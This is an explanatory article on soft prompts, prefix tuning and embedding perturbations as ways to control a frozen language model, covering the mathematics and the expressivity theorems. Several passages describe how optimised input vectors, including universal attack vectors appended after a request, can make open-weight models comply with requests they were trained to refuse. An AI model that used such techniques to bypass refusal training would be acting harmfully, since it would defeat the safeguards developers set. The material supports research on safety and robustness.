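# Soft prompts and embedding-level interventions: controlling a language model from its input layer

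## What happens to text before the first layer, and where can it be changed?

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) placed at the input of a language model to control its behaviour. The vectors go where word vectors normally would, but they need not correspond to any word. Soft prompts are one kind of embedding-level intervention, which changes the numbers entering a model's first layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Engineers use them to adapt one model to many tasks with few resources. They matter for AI safety because well-chosen input vectors can make a model answer requests that its developer trained it to decline, or stop it from giving a harmful answer that it would otherwise have given.

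### From a sentence to the next token

A program called a tokenizer splits a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. This prompt would plausibly become five tokens, though models split text differently. The model gpt-oss-20b is a convenient example because its dimensions are published. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run it. Its vocabulary has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

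The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, and in gpt-oss-20b it is a vector of 2,880 numbers. Our five tokens select five rows, which form a 5 by 2,880 matrix of 14,400 numbers. As Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) stress in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, the network computes with this matrix and no longer uses the text, so anyone who can alter the matrix can change the output without changing the visible text. The full embedding matrix contains about 579 million numbers. The model has a second matrix of the same size at the output end, and the two together account for 1.16 billion of its 20.9 billion weights.

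The matrix then passes through a stack of layers (24 in gpt-oss-20b). Each position in the prompt has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the token embedding. Every layer contains an attention block and a feedforward block, and each block computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The original embedding therefore remains one term in the sum after the last layer.

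Attention moves information between positions. The block multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another position's key decides how much the second contributes to the first; the value is what it contributes. For position i, with d as the length of the keys:

score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) / √d, for every position j up to and including i

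output(i) = the average of the values, weighted by the softmax of the scores

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each layer of gpt-oss runs 64 of these query computations, called heads, in parallel. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so in the example, the final position, "is", can use information from "capital" and "France", but they can't use information from "is". A few vectors added at the front of a prompt can therefore influence everything after them.

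The feedforward block works on each position separately, so, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) argues, the residual stream is the only channel by which one part of the network affects another across layers and positions. Apart from token order, which gpt-oss supplies inside its attention blocks, everything the prompt contributes to the answer must start in those 14,400 numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the output table, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software running the model then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally describes this loop, which continues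 until the draw produces a special stop token. If the first draw is "Paris", the model looks it up in the embedding table like any other token. In ordinary text generation, therefore, every vector that enters the first layer is a row of the embedding table.

### Real tokens are scattered points

The rows of the table form a finite set of points in a continuous space. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) defines them as a set of vectors e(v), one for each token v, in the space of all vectors of length d. Vocabularies have grown from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 (2023) to about 152,000 in Qwen2.5 (2024), according to *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026). *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 248,320 tokens for Qwen3.5-4B, each a vector of 2,560 numbers. Even with that many tokens, nearly all of the space is empty.

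A hard prompt is made of real tokens, so it can only use those points. The gpt-oss vocabulary allows roughly 3 × 10²⁶ different prompts of five tokens. The main difficulty is that no small step leads from one prompt to the next, so someone improving a hard prompt has to swap whole tokens and see what happens. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best hard prompt of reasonable length for a given model and task is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. This explains why search over tokens comes without guarantees, but it is a worst-case result whose proof relies on specially constructed networks, and people find useful hard prompts every day.

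The vectors in a hard prompt come from the model's embedding table. Soft prompts drop this restriction, as Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) explain in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, by using separate vectors whose numbers can be set to any value. If the soft prompt P has p vectors and the embedded text X has n, they are joined into one matrix [P; X] with p + n rows, which the network processes as usual. The soft prompt need not come first. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, draws it in the middle of a sequence and notes that it could go anywhere. Because a soft prompt's numbers vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust them a little at a time.

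A network ordinarily receives only token embeddings, so it may not respond sensibly to a vector that matches no token. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests this directly on a pretrained Qwen3 model. The experiment moves the embeddings of one seven-token instruction along a continuous path to those of another that differs only in the task word, and feeds the intermediate vectors straight into the model. The output was stable around the supported instruction and shifted towards other interpretations of the instruction farther along the path. The space between tokens is therefore evidently not just noise to the network. However, the experiment used one model with eight prompts per setting, so it is weak evidence of how wide such stable regions usually are.

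The second way of using the space is an embedding perturbation, a change added to the embeddings of the real tokens in a prompt. It doesn't add or remove positions. Saglam and Kalogerias optimised perturbations to make answers less harmful, and the changed vectors still decoded to the original words in every case when matched to the nearest row of the table. This is partly because their method limits how far an embedding can turn from its original direction.

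Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* that the token nearest to a soft-prompt vector does not show what the vector learned. They trained soft prompts of 256 vectors, starting each vector from the embedding of a real token. Across six models, between 84% and 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest one after training. Yet in five of the six models the vectors had moved far from that token, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34 (two vectors pointing the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0). A vector can be far from every token and still have a nearest one, so reading off the nearest tokens does not translate the soft prompt.

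### The places where behaviour can be changed

The input layer is one of several places to intervene in a language model. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM software toolkit for such interventions and sorts methods into four groups by what they change: the input, the model's weights or structure, its internal state as it runs, or the way it picks its output. This division is too coarse for soft prompts because text and vectors both count as input but require very different access to the model. Zhang and colleagues separate continuous inputs from vectors added in every layer and from changes to hidden states. The table below combines the two schemes.

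| Place | What changes | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The tokens of the prompt | Permission to send the model a prompt |
| Embeddings | The vectors entering the first layer, through a soft prompt or an embedding perturbation | An entry point that accepts vectors in place of token numbers |
| Added positions in every layer | Free vectors on which each layer's attention can draw, as in prefix tuning | Write access to the vectors or stored keys and values at every layer |
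| Activations at a later layer | The residual stream partway through, as in later-layer steering | Write access to the model's hidden states while it runs |
| Weights | The learned matrices themselves | A copy of the weights, or a fine-tuning service from the provider |
| Output probabilities | The logits, or the rule for picking a token from them | The logits at each step and control over the pick |

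The right-hand column gives the access needed to apply a change, but finding a good change can require more. Nordby points out that training a soft prompt by gradient descent requires access to both the model's parameters and its input embeddings. Saglam and Kalogerias estimated the useful direction from the model's outputs alone, so they needed write access to the embeddings but did not need to see the weights. Either method produces a small block of numbers that anyone with the access needed to apply it can reuse.

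Interventions in the same row can also differ in whether they add token representations or modify existing ones. Zhu and Zhu (2026) make this distinction in *One Token Can Be Enough*, observing that prompting adds new representations whereas steering modifies existing ones. Both are possible at the embedding layer, where a soft prompt adds positions and a perturbation modifies those already there.

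The table roughly follows the order of a forward pass, a single run of the computation from input to output. Weights don't fit neatly into this order because they are used in every layer and in the embedding table. After the text itself, the embeddings are the earliest place to intervene in a forward pass. But by the time anyone supplies a soft prompt, pretraining is over and the developer has usually shaped the model's behaviour as well. Earlier controls act on the training. For example, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

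### Refusal training and frozen weights

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune it into an assistant, which includes refusal training to teach the model to decline harmful requests. Open-weight developers often publish both versions. For example, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares Llama-2-7B with its safety-trained counterpart, Llama-2-7B-Chat.

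Saglam and Kalogerias list the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, while direct preference optimization trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. Models trained with any of these methods tend either to refuse a dangerous request or to comply with it, with little in between.

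In their standard form, all of these methods train on written requests, which enter the model through the embedding table. The usual tests also use written requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, for example, measures safety with 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories and uses GPT-4 to judge how many of the answers are harmful. A good score on such a test is evidence about prompts built from rows of the table, but it is not direct evidence about the rest of the embedding space, which neither the training nor the test covers. Saglam and Kalogerias make a similar point about text alone, that safety training learns from a finite set of examples while the possible inputs are effectively unlimited. Free vectors widen this gap further.

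Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use every option in the table above. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune a released model to get past its refusals, and that the company could not then add safeguards or revoke access. A soft prompt is a lighter option than fine-tuning because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Freezing the weights means that training can use them but not change them. Training still sends the error signal backwards through the whole network to calculate how to adjust the input vectors, but it updates only those vectors. The largest model Lester and colleagues used, T5-XXL, has 11 billion parameters, while a soft prompt of five vectors for it has 20,480. Removing the soft prompt restores the original model exactly.

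Freezing a model fixes its weights, but its behaviour can still change. Zhang and colleagues state that freezing does not guarantee that an attached soft prompt preserves the model's safety properties. They attached four soft prompts to a frozen model, trained for mathematics, code, science and instruction following. Although none of the four targeted refusal, the model's score on XSTest, a test of refusal behaviour, showed a mild and welcome change, rising from 80.4% to 88.2%.

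## How are soft prompts, prefixes and embedding perturbations made?

Soft prompts grew out of written ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), a model with 175 billion weights, could handle many new tasks if the user put a description of the task, a few worked examples, or both in front of the input. One model could serve many purposes without changes to its weights, but somebody had to write each prompt. Li and Liang also point out in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) that GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it could not make full use of a longer training set.

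The results also depended heavily on wording. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a small model, BERT-base, has to say where something is located. With the prompt "X is located in which country? Y", where Y is the blank, the model's first answer was right 31.4% of the time. Adding the word "In" before the blank raised this to 51.1%.

### Searching over words, then over vectors

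*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses a program to write prompts for models that fill in a blank in a sentence. The program adds the same few tokens to every input of a task and improves them by swapping one at a time. To find a replacement, it calculates the gradient of the right answer's log-probability with respect to the current token's embedding, which is the direction that raises the log-probability fastest. It takes the dot product of this gradient with every row of the embedding table, shortlists the tokens with the highest scores, runs the model once with each of them and keeps the best. For judging film reviews with the model RoBERTa, the search produced "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed between the review and the blank. With this prompt, RoBERTa got 91.4% of the test reviews right, against 85.2% with a hand-written one.

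The trial runs are necessary because the gradient is a reliable guide only close to the current embedding. For a small move δ, with g as the gradient,

change in log-probability ≈ g · δ

Swapping token u for token w moves the embedding by e(w) − e(u), and the embedding table fixes the length of that move. Shin and colleagues therefore used the formula only to shortlist tokens, 10 or 100 of them in the film-review experiments, and then ran the model again for each token on the shortlist.

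When a vector is free, the step δ can be as short as necessary. If the gradient g is not zero, a short enough step along it raises the log-probability, so the search doesn't need trial runs. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every vector in a prompt, so the search can update them all at once. This is the main reason soft prompts are easier to find than hard ones. However, gradient descent can stop at a prompt that is better than those nearby but not optimal.

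Researchers have continued to search over words since then. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) describes the original aim of replacing hand-written prompts as "somewhat obsolete", because newer models respond well to plain language. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with Prompt Distillation* (2025) is part of a later line of work that uses language models instead of gradients to find better wordings.

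Four groups switched to free vectors at almost the same time. Qin and Eisner (2021) note in *Learning How to Ask* that they submitted their paper in November 2020, before the manuscripts by Li and Liang and by Liu and colleagues appeared. Lester and colleagues developed prompt tuning in parallel with prefix tuning.

| Method | Where the free vectors go | Layers | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
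| Soft words (Qin and Eisner) | In place of the words in a sentence with blanks | Input layer, or all layers in a variant | Frozen |
| Prefix tuning (Li and Liang) | Before the text | Every layer | Frozen |
| P-tuning (Liu and colleagues) | Between the parts of a template | Input layer | Frozen for recalling facts, trained for language-understanding tasks |
| Prompt tuning (Lester and colleagues) | Before the text | Input layer | Frozen |

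Qin and Eisner illustrate the appeal of free vectors with the prompt "X performed until his death in Y", which is meant to retrieve the year X died. The prompt suits the singer Cab Calloway but not the painter Mary Cassatt. If its words become adjustable vectors, training can weaken "performed" and "his" so that they no longer imply a particular occupation and gender. Training can also strengthen a word by lengthening its vector. Qin and Eisner gave these effects as a reason for the method and did not find them by inspecting trained prompts.

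P-tuning mixes free vectors with real tokens. To have the model recall a fact, Liu and colleagues gave it three free vectors, then the subject of the question, then three more free vectors and the blank. They expected that small training steps from a random start might get stuck nearby, because pretrained embeddings sit at very distinct points. They also thought the vectors in a prompt should depend on one another. They therefore trained a small network to produce the vectors together, then discarded it and kept only its output. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they also trained the model's own weights, so those results do not show what free vectors can do alone.

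### Prompt tuning, step by step

Prompt tuning is the simplest of the four methods. Suppose that the task is to label film reviews. Lester and colleagues worked with T5, a model that gives every answer as text, so each training example would consist of a review X and the wanted answer Y, such as the word "positive". Training then goes as follows:

1. Create a matrix P with p rows, each as long as a token embedding, and fill it with starting values.
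2. Embed the review as usual and join the two matrices into [P; X].
3. Run the frozen model on [P; X] and calculate the probability it gives to Y.
4. Work backwards through the model to find how each number in P affects the logarithm of that probability.
5. Adjust P slightly in the direction that raises it, leave the model's weights alone, and go on to the next examples.

With θ standing for the frozen weights, the objective is to choose P so as to

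maximise the sum, over all examples (X, Y), of log Pr_θ(Y | [P; X])

If Y has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of each token's log-probability given the tokens before it. Lester and colleagues repeated the cycle 30,000 times, with 32 examples each time, and kept the version of P that did best on a separate set of examples. The same P then goes in front of every new review.

Before freezing T5, Lester and colleagues trained it to continue ordinary text for up to 100,000 further steps, about a tenth of the length of its original pretraining. T5 had learned to restore missing pieces of text marked with special tokens, and had never seen ordinary text without such markers. They suspected that a soft prompt alone would not easily override this behaviour. They did the extra training once and used the resulting model for all tasks. Without this extra training, the largest model still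 gave strong results, but some of the mid-sized ones failed on many tasks, often copying parts of the input or giving an empty answer.

Each soft-prompt vector for T5-XXL has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 parameters. The model has 11 billion parameters, roughly 537,000 times as many. A full copy of the model takes up 42 gibibytes, and the five vectors take up about 80 kilobytes at the same precision. Lester and colleagues normally used 100 vectors, or 409,600 parameters, which is still less than 0.01% of the model's parameter count.

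Lester and colleagues compared three kinds of starting values for P: random numbers, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the possible answers (averaged where an answer had several tokens). Starting from the answers worked best, but the differences, which were large in the smaller models, disappeared in T5-XXL. Qin and Eisner, however, found random starts nearly as good as informed ones in models far smaller than T5-XXL. Their task was different, and they drew their random vectors from a distribution fitted to the model's real embeddings, whereas Lester and colleagues drew each number uniformly from a fixed range. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The amount of data also matters. When Li and Liang had few training examples, random starting values for a prefix gave poor and erratic results, while starting from the activations of real words helped, even with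 irrelevant words such as "elephant".

The other choice is the length p. Lester and colleagues tried 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most of their models needed more than one, though T5-XXL did well with a single vector. Going beyond 20 brought only small gains, and more than 100 seemed to do slight harm in the larger models. For prefixes, Li and Liang found that the best length was 10 positions for turning data tables into sentences and 200 for summarising news. Longer prefixes fitted the training examples better but did slightly worse on new ones, a sign of overfitting.

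### Prefix tuning changes every layer

Prefix tuning also puts free vectors before the text, but it is not purely an input-layer method. Let h(i) stand for all the activations at position i, from every layer, and z(i) for the token there. Li and Liang define them by the rule

h(i) = P[i], if i is a prefix position

h(i) = LM(z(i), h(<i)), otherwise

LM is the frozen model's ordinary computation, and h(<i) are the activations at all earlier positions. At a prefix position, the activations come directly from a trainable matrix P rather than from the model's computation. P has one row for each prefix position and covers all layers.

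In GPT-2, the model that Li and Liang used for describing tables, these activations consist of attention keys and values. Every attention block therefore finds some extra keys and values in front of those from the text:

output(i) = the average of the prefix values and the text values, weighted by the softmax of the scores of both

The frozen matrices still compute the queries, keys and values of the real tokens. Training maximises the summed log-probability of the target output tokens, as in fine-tuning, but updates only P.

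A soft prompt also affects every layer, but only through what the model computes from it. If the soft prompt comes first and each position can use only earlier ones, its keys and values are the same for every text that follows, so it works exactly like a prefix whose values the model has computed. But a soft prompt can't reproduce every prefix, because a prefix has many more free numbers per position. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and embeddings, keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, one soft-prompt vector has 1,024 free numbers, while one prefix position has 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152. Li and Liang also tested free vectors at the input layer only, and these did clearly worse than prefixes on GPT-2.

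In T5, the encoder lets each position use later positions as well as earlier ones, so the activations of a soft prompt change with the text that follows it. Lester and colleagues count this as an advantage over prefixes, whose activations are the same for every input.

Papers do not always distinguish the two methods. *PTP* (2023), for example, describes prefix tuning as adding tunable embeddings to the input sequence, which fits only the input-layer version that Li and Liang tested for comparison. *PTP* attributes trainable vectors in every layer to a 2022 successor of P-tuning.

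Training P directly caused trouble. Li and Liang found it unstable, very sensitive to the starting values and to the size of the training steps, and slightly worse in its results. Their remedy was reparametrisation, which means expressing the numbers they wanted in terms of other numbers that are easier to train:

P[i] = MLP(P′[i])

P′ is a smaller matrix with the same number of rows, and MLP is a feedforward network that expands each row to full size. For the table task, each row of P′ had 512 numbers. Training adjusts both P′ and the network. After training, they produce the final P, and only P is kept. The network doesn't increase the size of the finished prefix, but it is large and takes up memory during training.

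It was unclear for some time why reparametrisation helps. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning*, argue that the benefit comes from tying keys and values together. Reparametrisation produces the key and value at each prefix position from the same row of P′, whereas without it training adjusts them independently. In their experiments, reparametrisation raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human-written texts) from 68.0 to 69.9 for describing restaurants from data tables. For summarising news, it raised the score on ROUGE-L, a similar measure, from 29.9 to 34.4.

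In a more telling test on five image-classification datasets, Le and colleagues dropped the expanding network and used the same vector for key and value. This also beat independent vectors, so the tying helps even without the network. They also prove that, with independent keys and values, the error in estimating the right prefix from n examples can shrink as slowly as 1/log n, while tied ones can reach a rate of about √(log n / n). The proof concerns a simplified problem with a single attention head, so the experiments are the better evidence. The explanation also fits prompt tuning, where a single vector feeds both the key and the value, and Lester and colleagues needed no reparametrisation.

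### Embedding perturbations

Changing the embeddings of real words is an older idea than the soft prompt. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used it to train better text classifiers. Write s for all the word embeddings of a text, joined into one long vector, and g for the gradient of the correct label's log-probability with respect to s. The perturbation is

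r = −ε · g / ‖g‖

The perturbation r points in the direction that lowers the correct label's probability fastest, and ε sets its length. At each training step, r was recomputed for each text, and the classifier was trained to give the right answer for both the original embeddings s and the perturbed embeddings s + r. The embeddings also had to be rescaled to a standard size, because otherwise the classifier could have made the perturbation negligible by learning embeddings with very large values.

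Miyato and colleagues did not see this as a defence against attackers, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and they presumed that an adversary could not access the embedding layer. Attackers often still can't access that layer when the model runs on somebody else's server, but they can if the model is open-weight.

The effect of a perturbation depends heavily on its direction. Miyato and colleagues replaced r with random noise as a control, and every version with optimised perturbations beat every version with noise. They attributed this to random directions being almost at right angles to the gradient in a space with many dimensions. The five-token prompt about the capital of France enters gpt-oss-20b as 14,400 numbers. A random direction in that space typically has a cosine similarity with the gradient of about 1/√14,400, or 1/120, so a small change in a random direction moves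 the log-probability about 120 times less than a change of equal length in the best direction.

Random noise can still be useful in training. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) added it to the embeddings while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, and the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 29.8% to 64.7%. The noise served to improve the weights during fine-tuning, not to control a finished model.

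To control a model that has already been trained, researchers optimise the perturbation and decide how large it may become. Qin and Eisner wrote their soft words as a real prompt plus a perturbation that starts at zero. They suggested keeping it small, by stopping training early or penalising size, because they reasoned that small perturbations produce activations more like those in the model's original training. At the input layer, this is equivalent to a soft prompt that starts from real words. Saglam and Kalogerias limit how far each embedding can rotate. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues set no limit in *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) because they wanted to know the worst that a model could be made to produce.

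Although Schwinn and colleagues call their vectors a perturbation, they leave the embeddings of the request alone and append free vectors after it, which makes the result a soft prompt. They avoided changing the request itself because that risked overfitting and could spoil the quality of the generated text. They froze the weights and optimised all the added vectors together. If V is the matrix of added vectors and Y the response that the attacker wants to a request X, an attack on one request chooses V to

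minimise −log Pr_θ(Y | [X; V])

A universal attack finds a single V that minimises the average of this negative log-probability over many requests. This is the same as maximising the average log-probability, so the objective matches that of prompt tuning except for the training examples and the position of the free vectors. A universal V can be attached unchanged to requests that weren't used to optimise it, whereas an attacker who optimises for a single request has to run a new optimisation for each further one.

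## What can an input-layer change make a frozen model do in principle?

Soft prompts and prefixes can affect the text only through attention, so their limits begin with the arithmetic of a single attention head.

### What a prefix does to one attention head

Take one position in the text, and let E(j) be the exponential of its score for text token j. Softmax divides each exponential by their sum, Z, so token j gets the weight w(j) = E(j)/Z. Now put a single prefix vector in front of the text, with an exponential score of E(p). The sum becomes Z + E(p), and the prefix takes the share

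a = E(p) / (Z + E(p))

The prefix does not alter the queries or keys of the text tokens, so E(j) stays the same and token j now gets

E(j) / (Z + E(p)) = (1 − a) · w(j)

Every text token loses the same fraction of its weight. Multiplying the weights by the values and adding up gives

new output = (1 − a) · original output + a · value of the prefix

Suppose the text has two tokens with exponentiated scores of 3 and 1, which give them attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Adding a prefix vector with an exponentiated score of 4 gives the prefix 4/8, or 0.5, of the weight and leaves the tokens with 0.375 and 0.125. The first token still gets three times as much weight as the second. If the values are single numbers, 8 and 4 for the tokens and −1 for the prefix, the output falls from 7 to 3, which is halfway between 7 and −1.

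*Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) presents the same equation as two parallel attention computations, one over the text and one over the prefix. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) uses the equation to derive two limits. No prefix can change the relative attention a head gives to the text tokens, and a prefix of one vector can only move the output towards one fixed point, by an amount that depends on the text. Both limits held when a prefix was applied to the first layer of pretrained LLaMA. Fine-tuning does not have these limits because it can change the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

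Petrov and colleagues experimented with a small transformer that had a single attention head and had learned only to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, and the head learned to attend to the largest digits first. With prefix tuning, the head still attended to the zeros first, and the output wasn't a sorted version of the input. They conclude that soft prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pretraining, but may fail on tasks that need new attention patterns. They add that the small number of parameters doesn't fully explain this, since fine-tuning the same number of weights can be enough to learn such a task.

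A longer prefix is less restricted because its value in the formula becomes an average over its vectors, weighted by their scores, which can vary with the text. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, the attention over the prefix positions hardly changed from one input to another. They suspect that each vector's two roles conflict, since it has to attract attention through its key and set the direction through its value. This seems at odds with Le and colleagues, who found that prefixes train better when one vector serves both roles. Both could be true if sharing a vector makes a prefix easier to learn but limits what it can express.

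A 2023 workshop abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* describes soft prompting and prefix tuning as "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. The abstract of the April 2024 version replaces "strictly" with "potentially". The weaker claim is safer because the formula covers one layer and language models have dozens.

### Attention patterns in deeper layers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that fixed attention patterns do not explain why prefixes perform poorly in modern models. They trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and compared attention patterns before and after, leaving out attention to the prefix and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one. Attention over the text had changed considerably, yet the prefixes still performed poorly.

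This evidence is thin, since it consists of final-layer attention maps for one example from each of two datasets. Wang, Chen and colleagues also compared the Qwen model's activations at layer 18 with and without a prefix. The similarity score, where 1 means no difference, was 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. They treat this as a close proxy for the change in attention patterns. But the mixing formula shows that a prefix changes activations even when all the attention ratios stay the same, so these scores can't establish whether the attention patterns changed.

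The two findings are compatible. Petrov and colleagues' limit compares heads that receive the same inputs, and only the first layer is sure to satisfy that condition. After the first layer, the prefix has already shifted the residual stream at the text positions, and the second layer computes its queries and keys from the shifted vectors. For two text tokens j and k,

w(j) / w(k) = exp(score(j) − score(k))

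so a ratio of 3:1 corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. If the shift turns this difference into −1.1, the ratio becomes 1:3. A prefix can therefore reverse a head's preferences in the second layer, though never in the first.

Researchers still disagree about why prefixes underperform. Wang, Chen and colleagues have not shown that prefixes can produce whatever attention pattern a new task requires, because a large change in attention is not necessarily the right one. The one-layer formula does not show that prefixes can't do this, either. How much control a prefix has over the deeper layers of a pretrained model is still an open question.

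The effect of a soft prompt also depends on whether it comes before or after the text. Petrov and colleagues note that their results still hold for a prefix moved behind the text, but not for a soft prompt placed there. Soft-prompt vectors placed after the text can attend to it, so from the second layer on, their keys and values depend on its content. Schwinn and colleagues placed their attack vectors in this position, after the request.

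An embedding perturbation can change the ratios from the first layer on, because it alters the vectors from which the model computes the text's own queries and keys. In the example with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a perturbation that raises the second token's score by ln 9 (about 2.2) increases its exponential from 1 to 9. The weights become 0.25 and 0.75, a change no prefix could make in that layer. Petrov and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that a fixed attention head can approximate any sparse pattern, in which each position attends to only a few others. The proof requires control over all the input embeddings. Perturbing the whole prompt provides this control, within any size limit the designer sets, but adding a prefix does not.

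### Why long inputs can dilute a prefix

The prefix's share of attention, a = E(p) / (Z + E(p)), falls as the text gets longer, because each further token adds to Z, including the tokens of the model's own reply. If all scores are equal, 20 prefix vectors get half of the attention when the text has 20 tokens, but only 1% when it has 1,980.

A prefix can compensate for a long input with higher attention scores. To take half of the attention from 1,980 tokens, 20 prefix vectors need exponentials 99 times as large as the tokens', which means scores about 4.6 higher. But the same prefix would then take 99% of the attention from a text of 20 tokens. Wang, Chen and colleagues consider this trade-off the real weakness of prefix tuning, especially now that models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Their measurements support the claim that longer prefixes disturb the model more, but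 they rely on the formula for the claim that long inputs dilute the prefix. Their remedy, which is no longer an input-layer method, takes the prefix out of the softmax and adds a separate trained term to the attention output, so that the prefix and the text no longer compete for a fixed total of attention.

Yu and colleagues prove related limits for hard prompts. If the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's (as its square root, for example), the prompt's effect on the average loss per token approaches zero as the answer gets longer. A prompt far longer than the answer makes the model treat all queries alike if they have the same length and last token. Prompts whose length stays proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, though the proof covers only certain models and tasks.

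These theorems rely on lengths growing without limit, so they don't show when an ordinary prompt becomes too short. They are also about the loss on a fixed answer. During generation, a prompt that determines the first few tokens of a reply changes the context for everything after them, so it can keep influencing the reply after its direct share of attention has become negligible.

### Universality theorems and the models built for them

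The mixing formula describes what a prefix can't do in one layer. A separate group of theorems covers how much a prompt could do in a model perfectly suited to it.

With real tokens, the number of prompts limits the number of behaviours. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model always picks the most probable next token, one-token prompts can produce at most V different texts. A soft-prompt vector can take infinitely many values, but the model must be able to turn different values into different texts. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer that does this with one two-head attention layer and a three-layer feedforward network. A single soft-prompt vector can make it produce any of the V^N possible sequences of N tokens.

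A second construction covers replies to a user. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign a one-token reply to each one-token message. A hard prompt of one token can select at most 3 of these assignments, but a single free vector can select all 27. The vector lists the wanted replies, and the model uses its weights to look up the right one. The gain was much smaller in the pretrained LLaMA-7B. Using each of its 32,000 tokens alone as the prompt produced 24,426 different completions, while a non-exhaustive search over values of one free vector produced 46,812 different ten-token sequences.

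Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, extend the idea to functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another. They assume the sequences have a fixed length, all numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the functions are Lipschitz, meaning there is a fixed limit on how fast the output can change with the input. For any error tolerance, they construct one transformer that can approximate every such function, given the right soft prompt. The construction rounds all numbers to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and gives each function its own prompt. Even when the input and output are single numbers, a grid of ten points allows 10 billion functions. The transformer has to handle all of the functions, so it is very large.

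Later constructions are more efficient. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, credit Petrov and colleagues with a 2024 result that gives approximation rates for prompting a model that has a single attention head. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) evidently describes the same result and adds that the required number of layers grows in proportion to sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shortens the prompts by replacing the activation function in the first layer of an eight-layer transformer with a specially chosen one.

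Hsu and Lai point out that these theorems all depend on particular weights, and that training isn't guaranteed to find such weights or come near them. The theorems show that frozen weights don't rule out flexible behaviour, but they give no reason to expect it from a given language model.

Hsu and Lai avoid this problem by using random weights. Their model is one untrained, single-head attention layer. They prove that, with probability one, every function in a broad class of smooth functions (Hölder functions on a compact manifold) has a soft prompt that makes the model approximate it. The model takes a single point as input and outputs a single number.

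The soft prompt works like a table of examples. Each of its n vectors represents one known point and the function's value there. Hsu and Lai choose the vectors so that the score for each known point falls with the square of its distance from the query. The attention output is then an average of the known values, weighted toward points near the query. This is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a standard statistical method. They also raise all the prompt's scores so that the query's attention to itself becomes negligible, which means a in the mixing formula is almost 1 and nearly all the output comes from the prompt. This is consistent with the limit on attention ratios, because with a single text token there are no ratios to change.

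A more accurate approximation needs a longer prompt. For the smoothest functions in the class, the bound on the error shrinks roughly as n to the power −2/(2 + d), where n is the number of prompt vectors and d is the number of dimensions of the input domain. Halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as many vectors in one dimension and 64 times as many in ten. The vectors also have to grow as n increases, although a wider model allows smaller ones. The prompt holds all the information about the function, so the theorem shows what attention can do with a good enough table, but it is not evidence that a short soft prompt can give a language model a new ability.

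### Failure cases and hard prompts

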